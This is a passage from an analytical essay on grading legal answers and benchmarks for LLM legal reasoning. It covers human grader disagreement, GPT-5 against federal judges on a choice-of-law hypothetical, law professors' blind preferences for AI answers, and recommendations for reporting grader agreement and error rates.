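
Most of the improvement came from avoiding wrong answers, which training on outcomes already teaches. The warrant labels raised completeness by 1.2 percentage points and accuracy by about half a point.

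### When experts disagree

Most of these tests use human marks as the standard, but human graders disagree too. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026) reviews how people and machines grade legal answers. In one American study from 1968, 17 law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of one professor's marks was 0.58, where 1 is perfect, and the reliability of the average of all 17 was 0.96. In Germany, 15 or 16 graders who had the model solution marked each of 15 practice exam scripts. The highest and lowest marks for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on the German scale of 0 to 18.

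A standard formula links the two American figures. If one grader has reliability r, the average of k graders has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r at 0.58, the reliability of the combined grade is 0.73 for two graders, 0.87 for five and 0.96 for 17. Adding graders reduces the effect of their individual quirks but does not remove a bias they share.

Disagreement among human graders also limits how closely a machine's marks can match theirs. If graders' errors are random, a perfect judge's marks would correlate at only √0.58, or 0.76, with one professor's marks, but at √0.96, or 0.98, with the average of 17 professors' marks. Nagl found that studies compare machines with different human references and rarely report how closely the human graders agreed. A correlation of 0.75 could therefore be close to the best possible result or well below it.

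Graders can disagree about whether the final answer is right. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam essay on partnership liability that three people and three language models marked. Two of the people judged the final answer wrong but the reasoning good, and gave the essay 4 and 3 points. The third gave it 0, objecting that the candidate had cited inapplicable provisions. The models judged the final answer right and gave the essay 4, 4 and 5.5, so two of them gave the same mark as a person who thought the answer was wrong.

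### Judges, rules and standards

Professional judges also give faulty reasons. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated with GPT-5 an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had run with 61 American federal judges. In the hypothetical case, a passenger has suffered $750,000 worth of pain, disfigurement and similar harm in a car accident. Kansas limits damages for such harm to $250,000, and Nebraska does not. The driver and passenger both lived in one state, and the accident happened in the other. The judge must decide which state's law applies.

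Some participants had to imagine sitting in a Wyoming court, where a rule requires applying the law of the place of the accident. Others imagined sitting in a South Dakota court, where an open standard calls for the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where both parties lived at the time of the accident.

| Law | Judges who gave the expected answer | GPT-5 |
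|---|---|---|
| Wyoming's rule | 10 of 13 | 100 of 100 |
| South Dakota's standard | 22 of 48 | 100 of 100 |

Posner and Saran also read the judges' written reasons. Of the 26 judges who gave an unexpected answer under South Dakota law, 14 reasoned that the driver and passenger did not share a home state. The driver had moved away by the time of the trial, but the legal test is where people lived when the accident happened. One of the 26 placed the passenger in South Dakota, where she had never lived.

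GPT-5's reasons contained no such errors. The comparison puts the judges at a disadvantage, because they had 50 minutes and no clerks. Posner and Saran also counted the judges' errors only in decisions they classed as wrong, and they describe the reasons for the other decisions as mostly sound. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often judges reach right decisions through faulty reasoning.

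Whether the 26 decisions were wrong is also debatable. Under South Dakota's standard, courts consider several connections, including where the injury happened and where the parties lived. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all took place there. Posner and Saran doubt that such a decision is necessarily an error.

If the standard allows either state's law, the judges' score rises from 52% to 95%, because all 26 decisions count as right. Fourteen of them would then be right even though their reasons include a mistake about the parties' home state. A grader can identify that mistake without deciding which state's law should apply.

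A single reference answer suits a rule better than a standard. A grader can usually treat a departure from Wyoming's rule as an error, although two judges avoided the rule by invoking a public policy exception. Under South Dakota's standard, grading against a single reference answer partly measures whether a model weighs the connections as the benchmark's builders did. GPT-5's perfect score shows that it consistently follows the builders' reading, but not that every other reading is wrong.

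### Preferring an answer is not grading its steps

If a question has no single right answer, researchers can ask experts which of two responses they prefer. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) did this with 16 American professors of contract law. The professors wrote short answers to 40 questions of the kind students ask after class. They then made 2,918 blind comparisons, each time choosing the answer they would rather give a student. They preferred the AI answer in 75% of comparisons between a professor's answer and one from Gemini 2.5 Pro or NotebookLM, both Google systems.

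The professors could also flag an answer as likely to mislead a student or hinder learning. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers and 12.1% of their colleagues'. This is evidence that the AI answers were useful and seldom seriously misleading, at least in these professors' judgment.

Comparing answers with each other suits legal questions because nobody has to write a reference answer. Sarath Sanga, one of the researchers, says in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, "Two opposing arguments can both be good." Nagl also reports an experiment in which comparing answers in pairs ranked them by quality more accurately than rubric scores did.

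The professors only chose between the two answers in each pair and did not mark either for correctness. An answer with a wrong step can win because the other answer is worse, or because it explains everything else more clearly. Suppose one explanation of why Maria's insurer can reject her claim discusses only the slow leak, while another discusses the leak at greater length and wrongly adds that the insurer never waived the deadline. A professor who had not read the waiver letter might well prefer the second. Longer answers tended to win in the study, though length and other features of style explained only part of the AI systems' lead.

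A win rate also depends on how strong the competition is. Individual professors won between 3% and 51% of their contests with the AI systems. According to *The Uncomfortable Lesson of “Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers”*, the professors had to answer briefly and generally without doing research, so the AI systems were competing against quick answers rather than the professors' best work.

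The professors often disagreed. On hypothetical cases, two professors who saw the same pair of answers chose the same one about 65% of the time. They would have agreed about 62% of the time if each had independently chosen Gemini's answer at its average rate for these questions, 74%. Agreement was higher on policy questions, at about 77%. Salinas and colleagues compared the agreement on each question with a calculated minimum and concluded that the professors shared a professional standard. Even if they did, we can't tell from their choices which steps in an answer's reasoning met it.

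### What a benchmark should publish

A benchmark should publish grader agreement for each criterion, because a total can hide disagreement, as the 4 points for the Thai essay did. A legal benchmark should have separate figures for finding the issues, stating the rules, applying them, getting the facts right and reaching the conclusion. It should report agreement among human graders alongside agreement between humans and the LLM judge, with both measured on responses written by models.

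It should also report results among right answers only, including how many faulty responses the grader catches and how many sound ones it wrongly flags. Readers can then correct the headline rate. If a grader catches a share c of the faulty responses, wrongly flags a share f of the sound ones, and flags a share p overall, the true share of faulty responses is

(p − f) / (c − f).

In Zhao and colleagues' balanced set, about 36% of the right answers had incomplete warrants. Their trained model flags 33.6% of incomplete warrants (c) and wrongly flags 15.8% of complete ones (f), so it would flag only about 22% of the right answers (p). The formula recovers roughly 36% from these rates, but it becomes unreliable when c and f are close together. For Llama-3.1-70B, an error of one percentage point in p would shift the estimate by about 11 points.

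Finally, a benchmark should explain how it treats sound arguments that are missing from its reference answer. German exam law forbids graders from marking a defensible and consistently argued solution wrong, although a weakly argued one may earn fewer points. Nagl found no study that had tested an automatic grader of legal answers on defensible solutions missing from the reference. A benchmark's builders could write some, such as a South Dakota opinion that chooses Kansas law without the mistake about where the parties lived, and publish how often their grader rejects them.
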